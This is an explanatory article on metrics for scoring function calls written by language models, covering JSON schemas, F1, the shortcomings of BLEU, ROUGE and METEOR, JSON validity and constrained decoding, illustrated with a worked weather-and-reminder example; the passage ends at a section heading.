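# Metrics for scoring function calls generated by language models

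## What a function call is and what is compared when it is scored

Function calling, also known as tool use, lets a language model do things that text alone cannot, such as fetch a weather forecast, send an email or update a database. The developer of an application describes a set of functions to the model. When a request needs one of them, the model writes a structured message, known as a function call or tool call, that names the function and supplies its arguments. A program outside the model reads the message and runs the function.

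Researchers score these calls by comparing them with a correct answer. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, attribute the earlier lack of a standard benchmark to the difficulty of collecting varied, real functions and of deciding when a call is valid. Validity is hard to judge because a call can go wrong in several ways at once, and because it can differ from the stored answer and still do what the user asked.

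### From the request to the running function

Every score will be applied to the same example request. A user asks an assistant for the weather in Paris and Lyon on 12 May 2026, and for a reminder at 8 am that day to pack an umbrella. The assistant has three functions available. `get_weather` takes a city, a date and, optionally, a temperature unit. `create_reminder` takes a text and a time. `search_flights` finds flights between two cities, which the user did not ask for.

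The application sends the model the user's words together with a tool schema for each function. A tool schema is a machine-readable description of a function: its name, its parameters, their types, and which of them every call must include. The schema for the weather function might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for a city on a given day.",
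  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Format YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "unit": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
               "default": "celsius"}
    },
    "required": ["city", "date"]
  }
}
```

The model has little to go on besides the conversation and the schema. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that it receives the schema and, later, the function's results, but never the function's code. OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests that developers test a schema by asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only what the model gets. Missing details can also make scoring less reliable. Without the note on the date format, "12 May 2026" would be as reasonable a value as "2026-05-12", and if a scorer accepted only one of them, the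 score would depend partly on luck.

The model then replies with no calls, one call or several, and OpenAI advises developers to assume several. Each call has an identifier, the function's name and the arguments, which OpenAI's interface delivers as a string of JSON text. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the same parts but names the arguments "input". The identifier lets the application match each result to its call but doesn't affect whether the call is right, so scoring concerns the name and the arguments.

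Next the application parses the message, runs the function and sends the result back to the model, which either writes further calls or answers the user. Since the model does not run the function, a scorer can compare the message with a correct one without running anything. Most scores for function calls are computed this way. The alternative is a state-based check, which runs the calls and compares the resulting state of the system with the expected state.

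The weather request needs three calls, none of which depends on the result of another. The Berkeley leaderboard has a category for such tasks, "parallel multiple", which *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) defines as having more than one available function, more than one required call, and no dependencies between the calls. Other benchmarks, such as NESTful, test chains in which the output of one call becomes the input of the next.

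### JSON, optional parameters and defaults

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a plain-text format for structured data. Its Internet standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), defines simple values (strings, numbers, true or false, and null) and two kinds of container. An object, in curly brackets, holds name/value pairs in no particular order. An array, in square brackets, holds values in a fixed order. Spaces and line breaks between elements have no meaning. So `{"city": "Paris", "date": "2026-05-12"}` and `{"date":"2026-05-12","city":"Paris"}` are different texts but the same object, and a scorer that parses them before comparing will treat them as equal.

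Several calls usually arrive as an array, which keeps their order, so whoever designs the score has to decide whether order counts. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) trained a very small model to operate Android phones. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, they accept a list of function names only if the order also matches. For the weather request, this rule would penalise a model for setting the reminder first, even though the order makes no difference to the user.

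A call must include every parameter in the schema's `required` list. All other parameters are optional, according to *object*, part of the JSON Schema reference manual. A call may also include parameters that the schema doesn't mention, unless the developer forbids them with a separate setting, so a weather call with an invented `country` argument would pass the schema above. Leaving out `unit` is valid, but writing `"unit": null` is not, because null is not a string.

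When a call leaves out `unit`, the missing value usually means the same as the default, according to JSON Schema's *Annotations*. But validation, which checks a call against its schema, does not fill in the default. The program that runs the function is responsible for that, and in the running example it treats a missing unit as Celsius.

The example assumes that OpenAI's strict mode, a setting that makes calls adhere reliably to their schema, is off. In strict mode, developers must list every parameter as required and forbid parameters that the schema doesn't define, and they mark a parameter as optional by allowing null as its value. The model would therefore have to write a value for `unit`, even if it is null.

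### The reference calls and five outputs

A benchmark stores a correct answer for each task. In the dataset behind Kavathekar, Donakanti and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Tasks*, for instance, every entry consists of a user's query, the tools on offer and the calls that answer the query. The calls in a stored answer are the reference calls. The weather request has three:

```json
[
  {"name": "get_weather",
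   "arguments": {"city": "Paris", "date": "2026-05-12", "unit": "celsius"}},
  {"name": "get_weather",
   "arguments": {"city": "Lyon", "date": "2026-05-12", "unit": "celsius"}},
  {"name": "create_reminder",
   "arguments": {"text": "Pack an umbrella", "time": "2026-05-12T08:00"}}
]
```

The reference spells out `"unit": "celsius"` although the schema does not demand it. Now suppose that five models answer the request:

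- **(a)** The three reference calls, followed by a sentence or two of ordinary prose.
- **(b)** The Paris forecast and the reminder, with no call for Lyon.
- **(c)** All three calls, but with `unit` left out of both weather calls.
- **(d)** All three calls, but with the date "2026-05-21" in both weather calls.
- **(e)** The three reference calls and a call to `search_flights` from Paris to Lyon.

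For the user, (c) is as good as the reference, because the program fills in Celsius. So is (e), apart from an unnecessary search that changes nothing. The calls in (a) all run if the program can separate them from the prose that follows, and otherwise none do. Output (b) leaves the user without a forecast for Lyon. Output (d) fetches the weather for a date nine days too late, without raising an error, because 21 May is a valid date.

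All five have counterparts in real evaluations. Kavathekar and colleagues read 200 responses from small models that had scored zero and found that some gave the correct answer and then continued into a new, unrelated query, which is a worse form of (a). Wrong dates are familiar enough that *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing errors, has a separate class for temporal errors alongside missing arguments and incorrect values.

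Omitting default values, as in (c), has lowered models' scores considerably. The specialist model that Rezagholizadeh and Samiee trained chose the right functions for all 965 test requests, but only 76.5% of its outputs matched the reference exactly. The reference calls contained two true/false settings that the model tended to leave out, and the phone software sets both to false when they are missing. The score rose to 100.0% under a second rule that allowed for this. That rule is rather loose, though, because it lets a model drop any optional argument. In their schema the body of a text message is optional, so a call that sends an empty message would pass.

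*VerifierBench* (2026) describes the same problem in a checking program written by a language model. The task was a DNA analysis with an optional mutation type that defaults to "insertion". The checker treated a missing mutation type as an empty string, so it rejected a correct call. It also accepted an output with an extra call, because it rejected extra calls only if they named an unexpected function. Such a checker would reject the flight search in (e) but accept a second, unnecessary forecast call for Paris.

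### Where an output can fail

An output is unreadable if the program cannot parse it into calls. It has the wrong function if a call names one that the task does not need or that does not exist. It has the wrong argument names if a call omits an argument it should have or includes one it should not. It has the wrong values if an argument with the right name has the wrong content, as the date does in (d). The set of calls is incomplete if it lacks a call that the task needs, such as the Lyon call in (b).

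Some of these failures are much more common than others. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) sorts the errors of three fine-tuned models on 200 of the leaderboard's parallel-multiple tasks. Each model produced unreadable output on at most 2% of the tasks. On 7% to 10%, it made the right number of calls but got a name or, more often, a value wrong. The three models made the wrong number of calls, usually too few as in (b), on 5.5%, 10% and 36% of the tasks. With only 200 tasks, a difference of a point or two between models means little, but the gap between 36% and the other two rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

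Counts like these depend on the order of the checks. In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) sorted errors with the Berkeley leaderboard's script, which first checks whether the output is readable, then whether it has the right number of calls, and later checks function names, argument names and values. Each output is counted under the first error that applies. An output that omitted the Lyon call and had the wrong date for Paris would therefore count as having the wrong number of calls, and the date error would not be counted.

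Benchmarks also categorize errors differently. *PluginEval* counts a needless call as an error only on requests designed so that a particular tool should not be used, so the flight search in (e) would not belong to that category. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), which tests chains of calls, has a category for calls that use a value before any earlier call has supplied it, an error that cannot occur with the weather request.

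Some checks need no reference calls. *RGFC* (2026) uses only the schemas to test whether the function name is in the list of registered functions, and then to measure what share of the function's required parameters the call includes. The flight search in (e) can pass both tests, since `search_flights` is a registered function and the call can include every required parameter. Only a comparison with the reference calls shows that the user never asked for a flight search.

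### Precision, recall and F1

Many of the comparisons with a reference come down to the overlap between two collections, the items in the model's output and the items in the reference. The items may be function names, argument names or whole calls. Three standard measures describe the overlap:

- precision = matching items ÷ items in the output
- recall = matching items ÷ items in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

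Suppose a reference has four items and an output has five, three of which match. Precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of items in the reference and output, which is 6/9, or 0.67. Wrong or needless items lower precision, and missing items lower recall.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If an output contains one correct item and nothing else, and the reference contains ten, precision is 1 and recall is 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. F1 therefore penalizes a model that avoids mistakes by outputting very few items. However, it does not distinguish omissions from additions. An output with three of four reference items and nothing else scores 0.86, and so does an output with all three reference items and one extra. Precision and recall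 must be reported separately to show which error occurred.

The formulas leave some details open. The matcher, the rule or program that decides whether two values or two calls are the same, determines what counts as a match. Repeated calls also need attention, because duplicates merge in a set, so two calls to `get_weather` contribute a single function name. Finally, when the right response is to make no call, which is called abstention, and the model makes none, every formula gives zero divided by zero. The scorer then has to set the result by convention, and 1 is a sensible choice.

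A benchmark's F1 score also depends on whether it is averaged over tasks or calculated from all items pooled together. Suppose one task has a single reference item, which the model gets right, and another has nine, for which the model gives nine items and gets three right. The two F1 scores are 1 and 0.33, with a mean of 0.67. Pooling the items gives an F1 of 0.40, because the longer task has nine of the ten reference items. Kavathekar and colleagues average over tasks, so in their results a request for one call counts as much as a request for nine.

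## Why BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR misjudge function calls

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR can give a wrong function call a higher score than a correct one because of how their formulas compare text. They are the best-known text comparison metrics from before language models could call functions. They count the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference, and need neither a parser nor a schema.

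### What the scores compute

All three scores start by splitting the output and the reference into tokens, which here are words and numbers. In the formulas below, c is the number of tokens in the output and r is the number in the reference.

Researchers at IBM proposed BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, where the alternative was to pay bilingual judges. Its main ingredient is n-gram precision. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU-4, the usual version, combines the precisions for runs of one to four tokens:

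- BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)
- BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a system could get a perfect score by translating only the few words it was sure of.

ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries, dating from 2004. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tokens that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has L tokens, precision is L ÷ c and recall is L ÷ r, and their F1 simplifies to:

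- ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (c + r)

The original formula has a setting that gives recall more weight than precision. The calculations below weight them equally.

With METEOR, another score for translations, Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to repair several weaknesses of BLEU, above all its lack of recall. Their program pairs each output token with at most one reference token. It pairs identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. Precision P and recall R count each pair as a match. The program then groups the pairs into chunks, which are runs of tokens that stand next to each other in the same order in both texts. "The president spoke to the audience" and "the president then spoke to the audience" share two chunks, because "then" interrupts the match. The score is:

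- Fmean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)
- penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched tokens)³
- METEOR = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

Fmean is an average that depends mostly on recall. The penalty grows as the word order departs from the reference, but it removes at most half of the score.

These designs are sensible for translation, because a translation that shares most of its words with a good reference, in roughly the same order, usually shares most of its meaning. Banerjee and Lavie compared the metrics with human ratings of seven Chinese-to-English translation systems. The correlation between each system's overall score and its average human rating was 0.964 for METEOR and 0.817 for BLEU. For individual sentences, METEOR's correlation with the human ratings was only 0.331. Even in translation, then, METEOR was much better at ranking systems than at scoring individual sentences. Individual outputs matter a great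 deal in function calling, because a program will run them.

### The argument against using them on calls

The argument has three premises:

1. The scores give credit for a shared token without regard to what the token does.
2. The tokens of a function call matter very unequally.
3. The order of the arguments in a call carries no meaning, but all three scores depend on the order of the tokens.

If these are true, a wrong call can outscore a correct one. This can happen when the wrong call keeps nearly all of the reference's tokens in place but gets an important one wrong, while the correct call differs from the reference in ways that don't matter.

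The Paris forecast from the running example illustrates the second premise. Changing "12" to "21" in the date alters one token and makes the call useless, while leaving out the unit removes two tokens and changes nothing. In a more serious example from *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a trading agent to buy 150 shares. If the agent writes "Sell" instead of "Buy", it does the opposite of what the user wanted. The order still has a ROUGE-L score of 0.917, because eleven of its twelve tokens are right when it is split into words and numbers.

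The JSON standard defines an object as an unordered collection, so reordering the arguments in a function call doesn't change its meaning. Reordering can still change the call's score, because all three metrics depend on token order. BLEU matches runs of two to four tokens, ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, and METEOR applies a penalty when the matched tokens are split into more chunks.

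### The Paris call, scored three ways

Written compactly, the reference call for Paris is `get_weather(city="Paris", date="2026-05-12", unit="celsius")`. Lower-casing it and splitting it at every character that is not a letter or a digit gives ten tokens:

get · weather · city · paris · date · 2026 · 05 · 12 · unit · celsius

This form omits the words "name" and "arguments" from the JSON message. Including them would slightly raise every score below without changing which call scores better.

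Suppose one model writes the date as 2026-05-21 and gets everything else right. Nine of its ten tokens match in order, so ROUGE-L is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.900. For BLEU, the wrong token breaks one of the ten single tokens, two of the nine pairs, three of the eight triples and three of the seven runs of four, so the precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7. Their product is 0.25, and the BLEU score is its fourth root, 0.707. For METEOR, precision, recall and Fmean are all 0.9. The matched tokens form two chunks, one on each side of the error, so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/9)³, or about 0.005, and the score is 0.895.

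Another model writes a correct call but leaves out the unit. All eight of its tokens match the ten-token reference, so ROUGE-L is 16 ÷ 18 = 0.889. All four BLEU precisions are 1, but the brevity penalty lowers the score to e^(1 − 10/8) = 0.779. METEOR has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, which gives an Fmean of 8 ÷ 9.8 = 0.816. The matches form a single chunk, so the fragmentation penalty is too small to change the score at three decimal places.

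A third model writes the correct call with its arguments in reverse order: unit, date, city. The longest common subsequence is "get weather date 2026 05 12", so ROUGE-L is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.600. For BLEU, all ten single tokens match, but only six of the nine pairs, two of the eight triples and one of the seven four-token sequences do, which gives 0.393. METEOR matches every token, so Fmean is 1. The matches form four chunks, so a penalty of 0.5 × (4/10)³ = 0.032 lowers the score to 0.968.

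| Call | Does it do what the user asked? | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | No | 0.900 | 0.707 | 0.895 |
| Unit left out | Yes | 0.889 | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Arguments in reverse order | Yes | 0.600 | 0.393 | 0.968 |

Each metric scores the wrong call above at least one correct call. ROUGE-L scores it above both. BLEU scores it above only the reordered call, because reordering breaks up most of the long runs, while leaving out the unit doesn't lower precision. METEOR scores it above only the call without the unit, because Fmean depends mostly on recall and the penalty for order is mild. For each metric, any pass mark low enough to accept both correct calls would therefore also accept the wrong one. Averaging the three scores doesn't solve the problem, since the wrong call averages 0.834, the call without the unit 0.828 and the reordered call 0.654.

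Averaging over many tasks removes such errors only if they are random, and they can be systematic. The phone model that Rezagholizadeh and Samiee trained tended to leave out settings whose defaults were correct. On requests like this one, a model that always left out the unit would average 0.889 by ROUGE-L, and a model that always got the day wrong would average 0.900, however many requests the benchmark had.

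### How well the premises hold up

The scores ignore what a token does, but BLEU does not count every shared token equally, because a token in the middle of a call belongs to more runs than a token at the end. If the model writes "fahrenheit" for "celsius", the last token, BLEU is 0.880. If it writes "Lyon" for "Paris", which comes earlier, BLEU is 0.658. The wrong city is the worse mistake, but it scores lower only because of its position. If the reference had listed the city last, the wrong city would have scored 0.880. ROUGE-L is 0.900 for both errors.

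Later versions of these scores weight words unequally. Denkowski and Lavie (2011) added a distinction between content words and function words to METEOR, and *N-Gram Matching Metrics*, a web page on translation scores, lists a 2004 variant of BLEU that weights n-grams by their frequency. METEOR's distinction would help little with the Paris call, which has no articles or prepositions to discount. Frequency weights might help somewhat, because "get" and "date" would occur in nearly every weather call and "12" in few. But word counts cannot show that the schema gives `unit` a default, so the call without the unit would still wrongly lose points.

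The problem of argument order is easier to avoid, because it arises only when these metrics compare raw text. A scorer could instead parse each call, fill in the defaults and sort the arguments by name before comparing the texts. Both correct Paris calls would then match the reference exactly and score 1 on BLEU and ROUGE-L and 0.9995 on METEOR, whose penalty never reaches zero. The wrong-date call would keep its old scores.

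This repair removes most of the reason for using the scores, however. It needs a parser and a schema, and text overlap looked convenient because it avoided both. Once the calls are in a standard form, a perfect score means only that the two texts are the same, which a direct comparison would show without n-grams. The scores would still be useful if they ranked imperfect outputs sensibly, but they don't. The reference call for the reminder has the text "Pack an umbrella" and the time 08:00. Suppose one model writes "Take an umbrella" and gets the time right, and another copies the text exactly but sets the reminder for 20:00. Each call has one wrong token out of eleven. Both score 0.909 on ROUGE-L, and both score 0.905 on METEOR if "take" and "pack" do not count as synonyms. BLEU ranks the worse call higher, with 0.807 for the reminder that arrives twelve hours late and 0.702 for the harmless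 rewording.

BLEU also works poorly on short outputs, which function calls often are. It multiplies the precisions for runs of one, two, three and four tokens, so the score is zero whenever one of them is zero. Banerjee and Lavie objected that this could make BLEU scores for single sentences meaningless. For example, if the reference is `create_reminder(text="Umbrella", time="08:00")` and a model writes the time before the text, no run of four tokens matches and a correct call scores zero. A call without arguments may have only two tokens, and therefore no runs of four at all. Researchers avoid the zeros with smoothing, which adjusts the counts, but the score still depends on the same tokens.

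### What researchers have found

Few researchers have tested text-overlap scores on function calls. In their study of small models, Kavathekar and colleagues dismiss BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR in one sentence, as measures of structural correctness and code similarity that do not suit a study of function calls. They object to the scores because of their purpose, but don't describe that purpose quite accurately, since the scores were designed to evaluate translations and summaries. A score made for one purpose may also serve another, and the study does not compare the scores with anything, so it offers no evidence that they are unsuitable.

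Agarwal and colleagues trained a small model to send each request to the cheapest language model likely to write the right calls. To do this, they needed to label many calls from eight language models as right or wrong. They considered BLEU and similar scores but rejected them because wrong calls can have a high BLEU score, and correct calls with cosmetic differences can have a low one. They give no figures, but the Paris call shows both problems, with 0.707 for the wrong date and 0.393 for the correct call in reverse order.

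Their example of a wrong call with high BLEU, however, has its arguments in the wrong order, which is an error only when a function takes its values by position, as in `subtract(5, 3)`. In a JSON call each value has a name attached, so a different order is only cosmetic. Agarwal and colleagues settled on AST matching, which parses the calls and compares their parts. They also tried having a strong language model judge the calls, but found that it often accepted calls whose values were subtly wrong.

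Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on a task that is roughly the reverse of function calling. The model turned an intention and a list of named values, such as a pub's name and price range, into a sentence. They scored the sentences with BLEU and with slot accuracy, the share of the input values that appear in the sentence. Across four datasets and several ways of presenting the input, BLEU ranged from 0.12 to 0.26 and slot accuracy from 0.65 to 0.94.

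BLEU and slot accuracy differ most on a large set of dialogues about hotels, restaurants and similar topics, where the plainest form of input gave a BLEU score of 0.16 and a slot accuracy of 0.94. On sentences about video games, the same form of input gave 0.21 and 0.80. The video-game sentences scored higher on BLEU although they left out a fifth of the values, while the dialogue sentences left out only about a twentieth. This is partly because BLEU scores aren't fully comparable across datasets, which differ in how many reference sentences they offer for each input, and more references give more chances to match. The two metrics agreed better within a single dataset, and the same form of input scored best on both in three of the four datasets.

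In that study, BLEU was somewhat useful for choosing between versions of a system on the same data, but its absolute level meant little. This finding may not apply to function calls. GPT-2 was writing sentences, which can be worded well in many ways, and that is enough to explain why mostly accurate output scored so low. A function call has few acceptable forms, so the greater worry is that wrong calls score high, and the dialogue study provides little evidence about that.

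### Replies and free text

These scores have some use, because a model that uses tools also writes text that isn't a call. After the weather function has run, for example, the model tells the user what to expect in Paris and Lyon, and it can word that reply well in many ways. An exact comparison with a stored reply would fail nearly all of them, whereas a score based on shared words at least gives partial credit.

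Some evaluations use exact matching for calls and text-similarity metrics for replies. In *Granite-Function Calling Model*, Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues (2024) score calls by F1 on exact names and values, arguing that a call will not run unless everything in it matches the function's specification. For the replies in API-Bank, a collection of dialogues in which an assistant uses tools, they follow API-Bank's own practice and report ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning. On the easier API-Bank dialogues, Cohere's Command-R had the joint highest F1 for function names among nine models, 0.93, but its replies had a BLEU score of only 0.07, compared with 0.47 for the best model. Command-R may have written poor replies, or good ones in different words from the reference, and the BLEU score does not show which.

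Overlap scores also don't closely match what users think of a reply. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (Liu, Zhou and Wilson, 2021) compared a range of scores with people's preferences between replies from search assistants and found only weak agreement. METEOR did best overall among the scores for single replies. Scores that compare numerical representations of words might be expected to handle paraphrase better, but they generally predicted preferences less well than scores that count shared words. METEOR was therefore a reasonable choice for scoring replies automatically in 2021, for lack of anything better.

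Since then researchers have increasingly used language models as judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveys 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, though only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human ratings. BLEU and ROUGE remained in wide use, mostly alongside newer scores. The survey covers open-ended writing and leaves out tasks whose outputs can be checked by running them or by exact correctness. It therefore largely excludes function calls but covers replies to users.

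Free text inside a call, such as the reminder's message, is harder to score because it has many acceptable wordings. Applying ROUGE-L to this argument and comparing the others exactly works poorly when the text is short. If the reference is "Pack an umbrella", then "Take an umbrella" and "Buy an umbrella" both score 0.667, although only the first is what the user meant. "Do not pack an umbrella" means the opposite but scores higher, at 0.75.

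## Whether the output can be read: JSON validity

A program must be able to read a message before it can run the function call inside it. JSON validity is the share of a model's outputs that a program can read. Researchers often report it first because it takes little compute and needs no reference calls. However, the term can refer to several different tests, and an output can pass all of them without doing anything the user asked for.

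### Four conditions behind one number

An output can meet four conditions, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

1. The text parses as JSON.
2. The parsed value has the expected outer shape. In the running example, this is an array of objects that each hold a `name` and an `arguments` object.
3. Every call names a function that exists.
4. The arguments of every call fit that function's schema, with all the required names, the right types and only allowed values.

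The function name comes before the schema because a checker needs the name to look up the schema. The two usual scores are:

- parse rate = outputs that parse as JSON ÷ all outputs
- schema validity = outputs that meet all four conditions ÷ all outputs

Here are six possible replies to the weather request:

| Output | Parses | Shape | Function exists | Fits schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Par` | No | | | |
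| `"I cannot check the weather."` | Yes | No | | |
| `[{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}]` | Yes | Yes | No | |
| `[{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}]` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `[{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris", "date": "soon"}}]` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `[]` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second reply parses because the JSON standard allows a single quoted string as a complete text. The fourth lacks the required date. The fifth gives "soon" as the date and passes, because the schema requires only a string and mentions the date format only in a description, which a validator ignores. If the schema had a pattern for dates, the same reply would fail. Schema validity depends on how detailed a benchmark's schemas are, so rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

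The empty list meets every condition because it contains no calls to check. It is the right answer when no function fits the request, but a model that always wrote `[]` would score 100% on parse rate and schema validity without ever calling a function.

"Parse rate" can mean the share of outputs that are valid JSON or the share that also match a schema. Kavathekar and colleagues describe theirs as adherence to a "valid and expected JSON structure", but their formula counts every valid JSON object. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, count only outputs that parse according to the specified schema. A model that always wrote valid JSON with a misspelt argument name would score 100% by the formula and 0% by the stricter definition.

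### How the reader program changes the score

Output (a), the three reference calls followed by a sentence or two of prose, has no fixed score, because the result depends on the program that reads it:

- A strict parser treats the whole output as one JSON text. It finds prose after the closing bracket and rejects the output, so (a) scores 0.
- An extracting reader searches the output for an array and parses only that. It finds the three calls, so (a) scores 1.
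- Repair by rule edits the text until it parses, for instance by adding a missing bracket or deleting whatever follows the last one. Here (a) scores 1.
- Repair by a second prompt passes the broken output to a language model and asks for valid JSON. Again (a) should score 1, unless the second model makes a mistake of its own.

Over the five outputs (a) to (e), the parse rate is 0.80 with the strict parser and 1.00 with the other parsers. The strict parser rejects one output that contains exactly the reference calls, but accepts (b), which omits Lyon, and (d), which has the wrong date.

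The rule an extracting reader uses to find the array also matters. If the prose in (a) ended with "[forecasts may change]", a reader that took everything from the first opening bracket to the last closing bracket would include that prose and fail. A reader that took the last array could return calls for the wrong query if the model continued into a new query, as some of the small models in the study by Kavathekar and colleagues did. The researchers did not try to recover calls from such outputs because they saw no pattern that a program could use.

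*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much the program that extracts an answer can affect the score, though it tested arithmetic word problems, not function calls. Qwen3-8B answered each of 1,319 problems once, and three programs extracted the final number from the same stored text. Accuracy was 90.37% when taking the last number, 87.87% when taking the number after a set marker, and 54.59% with a looser search for phrases such as "answer is", because that search sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

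The limit on output length can also make a good model look unable to write JSON. On the same problems, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of the answers, and accuracy was 51.55%. With 1,024 tokens, 0.2% were cut off and accuracy was 93.18%. Truncation does more harm to a function call than to an answer to a word problem, because an array without its closing bracket does not parse at all.

Repair makes sense in a product, but in a test it mixes the model's ability with that of the repair program, so a parse rate after repair is useful only alongside the rate before it. In *HobbyLM*, Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026) deploy a 500-million-parameter model with tools by starting its reply with an opening bracket, replacing the function name with the closest valid one, and repairing the JSON if necessary. An invented function name therefore becomes a real one that the model never wrote.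 In the benchmark *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing*, Song, Tang and colleagues (2025) go further and use a second prompt to convert calls in another notation into JSON before scoring.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is usually a word or part of a word. A program called a grammar engine takes part in every step:

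1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The engine checks which tokens could continue the text without breaking the format, and sets the probability of all others to zero.
3. The engine scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. The system picks a token from those that remain, adds it to the text and starts again. The engine allows the model to stop only when the JSON is complete.

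If the engine builds its rules from the tool schemas in the running example, it allows only the three available names after `"name": "` and only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" after `"unit": "`. It also blocks the bracket that closes the arguments until the call has a city and a date. But it allows nearly any text as the city and any string as the date.

Constrained decoding removes invalid outputs without necessarily replacing them with correct ones. Suppose a model is about to name the function for the Paris forecast. Without constraints, it would write `get_weather` 30% of the time, `search_flights` 20% of the time and `search_weather`, which does not exist, 50% of the time. Suppose also that "search" and "get" are single tokens. Both are allowed, so the model still begins with "search" 70% of the time. The engine then blocks "_weather", leaving "_flights" as the only way to continue. The model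 therefore calls `search_flights` 70% of the time and `get_weather` 30% of the time. Validity rises from 50% to 100%, but the correct call is no more frequent, and half of all outputs change from an error that any program would catch to an unnecessary flight search that runs.

Validity does not always reach 100%, because engines do not support every feature of JSON Schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on about 10,000 real schemas. It defines the compliance rate as the share of the schemas an engine accepts for which the output complies. Among schemas for function calls, the small model Llama 3.2 1B complied with 90% without an engine and with 96% under the best open-source engine. OpenAI's engine accepted only 89% of these schemas, but its output complied with every one it accepted. The compliance rate therefore has to be read together with the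 share of schemas that the engine accepts.

Larger schemas were much harder: on those with 100 to 500 fields, the small model complied with 13% unaided and 41% with the best engine. Geng and colleagues also found that some engines block valid output and some let invalid output through. These results date from January 2025, and the engines may have improved since, but whether a hosting service can keep its promise of valid output still depends on which parts of JSON Schema its engine covers.

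### What constraints repair and what they leave

Ganesan and colleagues fine-tuned HobbyLM on 268,000 examples with one call each and tested it on 400 others. When they added constrained decoding that allowed only valid function and argument names but left the values free, the rate of invented parameters fell from 3.8% to 0.0%. The exact-match rate stayed at 38.5% (154 of the 400 tasks).

The remaining errors were calls to a valid but wrong function and values written differently from the reference, such as "us" for "US". A grammar built only from names cannot prevent these errors. Removing the invented parameters did not fix any failed task, which makes sense because it helps only when everything else in the call is right.

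Constraints helped much more in a study of web requests. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) asked 24 open models to write JavaScript code that sends a request to an online service. The 395 synthetic tasks covered four services, including Google Calendar and Slack, and another 28 tasks came from real code on GitHub. In one version the model had to choose the request's address, method and arguments, and in the other it was given the address and method. The researchers automatically translated each service's machine-readable specification into constraints.

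Without constraints, 31% of requests on the synthetic tasks went to an address and method that did not exist. When the researchers supplied the right ones, 39% of outputs contained an argument that the specification does not define. Constrained decoding reduced both rates to zero. Correctness also rose, but most of the full requests were still wrong:

| Synthetic tasks | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Runnable, unconstrained | Runnable, constrained |
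|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the whole request | 13% | 28% | 92% | 81% |
| Address and method given | 26% | 57% | 98% | 85% |

The averages leave out models that produced no runnable code. Several models produced runnable code only with constraints, so the two columns cover slightly different sets of models and the gains are approximate. The share of outputs that ran fell with constraints, perhaps because they pushed models towards text they would not normally write. On the 28 real tasks, each worth 3.6 points, constraints improved the average but made 6 of 23 models worse when they wrote the whole request.

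The web requests are code, which is harder to write than a JSON call, and Maninger and colleagues warn against applying results from one setting to the other. Still, constraints help most when a model makes many errors that a specification rules out, which explains why they doubled correctness in that study and added nothing in HobbyLM. About a third of the web requests had such an error, but few of HobbyLM's calls did.

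*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows the same limit on the Berkeley leaderboard. It lists cases in which a model wrote prose instead of a call, miscapitalized an argument name or invented a function, and constraints fixed all of these. Other constrained outputs fitted the schema but still failed, because a location's value differed from the reference value or because the model left out an optional city.

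### Whether forcing a format makes answers worse

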